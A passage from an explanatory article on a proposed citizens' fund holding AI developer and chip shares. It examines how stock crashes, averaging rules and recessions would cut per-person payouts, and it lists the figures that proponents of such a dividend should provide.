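The December figure follows a one-day fall of 6.4%. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that fall, along with one-day falls of 12.3%, 10.7% and 7.9% in November. Somebody who invested in January is still well ahead, but a politician who promised $103 a year in June would have had to explain a payment of $66 by December.

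Sanders introduced his bill four days before the record close. If all of the fund's shares had lost a quarter of their value since then, the fund would be worth $5.25 trillion and the maximum payment would be about $770 per person. That is probably too low, because the two big developers gained value while chip companies lost it. Using the latest valuations for half of Anthropic and half of OpenAI, and taking a quarter off everything else, gives about $5.9 trillion, or roughly $870 per person. This is still a guess, because the large cloud companies may have lost less than a quarter.

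The bill bases the payout on the average of the fund's month-end values over the fiscal year, which runs from October to September. This doesn't protect the payout much when prices fall. If a fund moved exactly with the chip index, and the index stayed at its November level until next September, the fund's average for the year would be 24% below its value at the end of September 2026. A five-year average would reduce the first year's cut to about 5%, if the fund had stayed at its September 2026 value for the previous four years. The payout would then keep falling gradually if prices didn't recover.

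A narrow fund could have done much better or worse than the index. Nvidia lost 25.5% in November, while Broadcom, which also designs AI chips, lost only 0.6%. Chip stocks fell even though worldwide chip sales in September were almost two and a half times those of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026). A forecast that applies this year's sales growth to a fund's value can therefore be badly wrong.

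Owning developers as well as chip companies spreads the risk, but both depend on the same customers. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. If its revenue grows more slowly, it can afford fewer chips, and a citizens' fund could lose money on both its developer and chip holdings.

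### Would the money arrive when people need it?

AI shares can insure people against losing their jobs to AI, as Korinek and Lockwood suggest, only if AI companies keep the profit. The table uses the Sanders bill's $1,029 as a starting point and assumes, for illustration, that the fund either doubles or halves in value:

| What happens | Workers | Most Congress could pay per person |
|---|---|---|
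| AI replaces many workers and its makers keep high profits | Lose jobs | $2,058 |
| AI replaces many workers, but competition passes the savings to customers | Lose jobs | $515 |
| AI disappoints investors and the crash causes a recession | Lose jobs | $515 |
| AI disappoints investors, but the rest of the economy does well | Keep jobs | $515 |

Workers lose jobs in three of the four situations, and the payment falls in two of those three. An AI company can replace workers without being profitable, as in the second row. For example, a cheap open-weight model could do a translator's job and leave very little profit for any fund to collect. The translator would benefit from lower prices elsewhere but would have lost a salary.

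In the last deep recession before the pandemic, the PHLX index of chip shares fell 44%, from 352.82 in September 2008 to 198.24 in November, while American employers were cutting hundreds of thousands of jobs each month. A fund that held those shares and paid out 5% of its current value would have cut a $1,029 payment to about $580. An AI slump would probably have different causes, but payments would again fall while people were losing their jobs.

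A recession that starts with AI could be worse for the fund than 2008 was for chip companies, because the fund's companies would be at the centre of it. If developers cancelled data centres, construction workers would lose their jobs at the same time as chip shares fell. The government would also collect less tax, so it would struggle more to top up the payments from the ordinary budget.

Even when the insurance works, it replaces only a small part of a salary. A worker who lost a $50,000 job would receive $2,058, about 4% of their old income. Everyone else would receive the same payment, including people whose salaries had risen. If Congress instead divided $350 billion among 34 million people who had lost their jobs, each would get about $10,300. The bill would allow this, but the promise of a cheque for everyone would make it politically difficult.

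A cash reserve could keep payments steady through a slump. Two years of payments at $1,029 per person per year would take $700 billion, a tenth of the Sanders fund. If the fund couldn't sell shares and received $70 billion a year in dividends, it would have to pay nothing for ten years to build that reserve. A fund that could sell shares when prices were high could build the reserve much faster, though its managers would have to resist pressure to spend the money before a slump.

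### Figures to ask for

Anyone who promises a dividend should be able to provide:

- the amount the fund will own per citizen, how it pays for the assets, and the yearly interest if it borrows
- for chips, the rental price from completed deals, the share of hours that customers pay for, and the full cost of the system, including the building and power connection
- the expected yearly fall in rent, the money held back for replacements, and the payment if the chips last two years less than planned
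- for shares, the cash dividends the companies actually paid in the past year, as a percentage of their current value
- the date of the valuation, who set it, and the payment if it falls by a quarter or a half
- whether the fund may sell assets, and how many it would need to sell each year
- the number of recipients, and what the fund would pay in a year when many of them had lost their jobs
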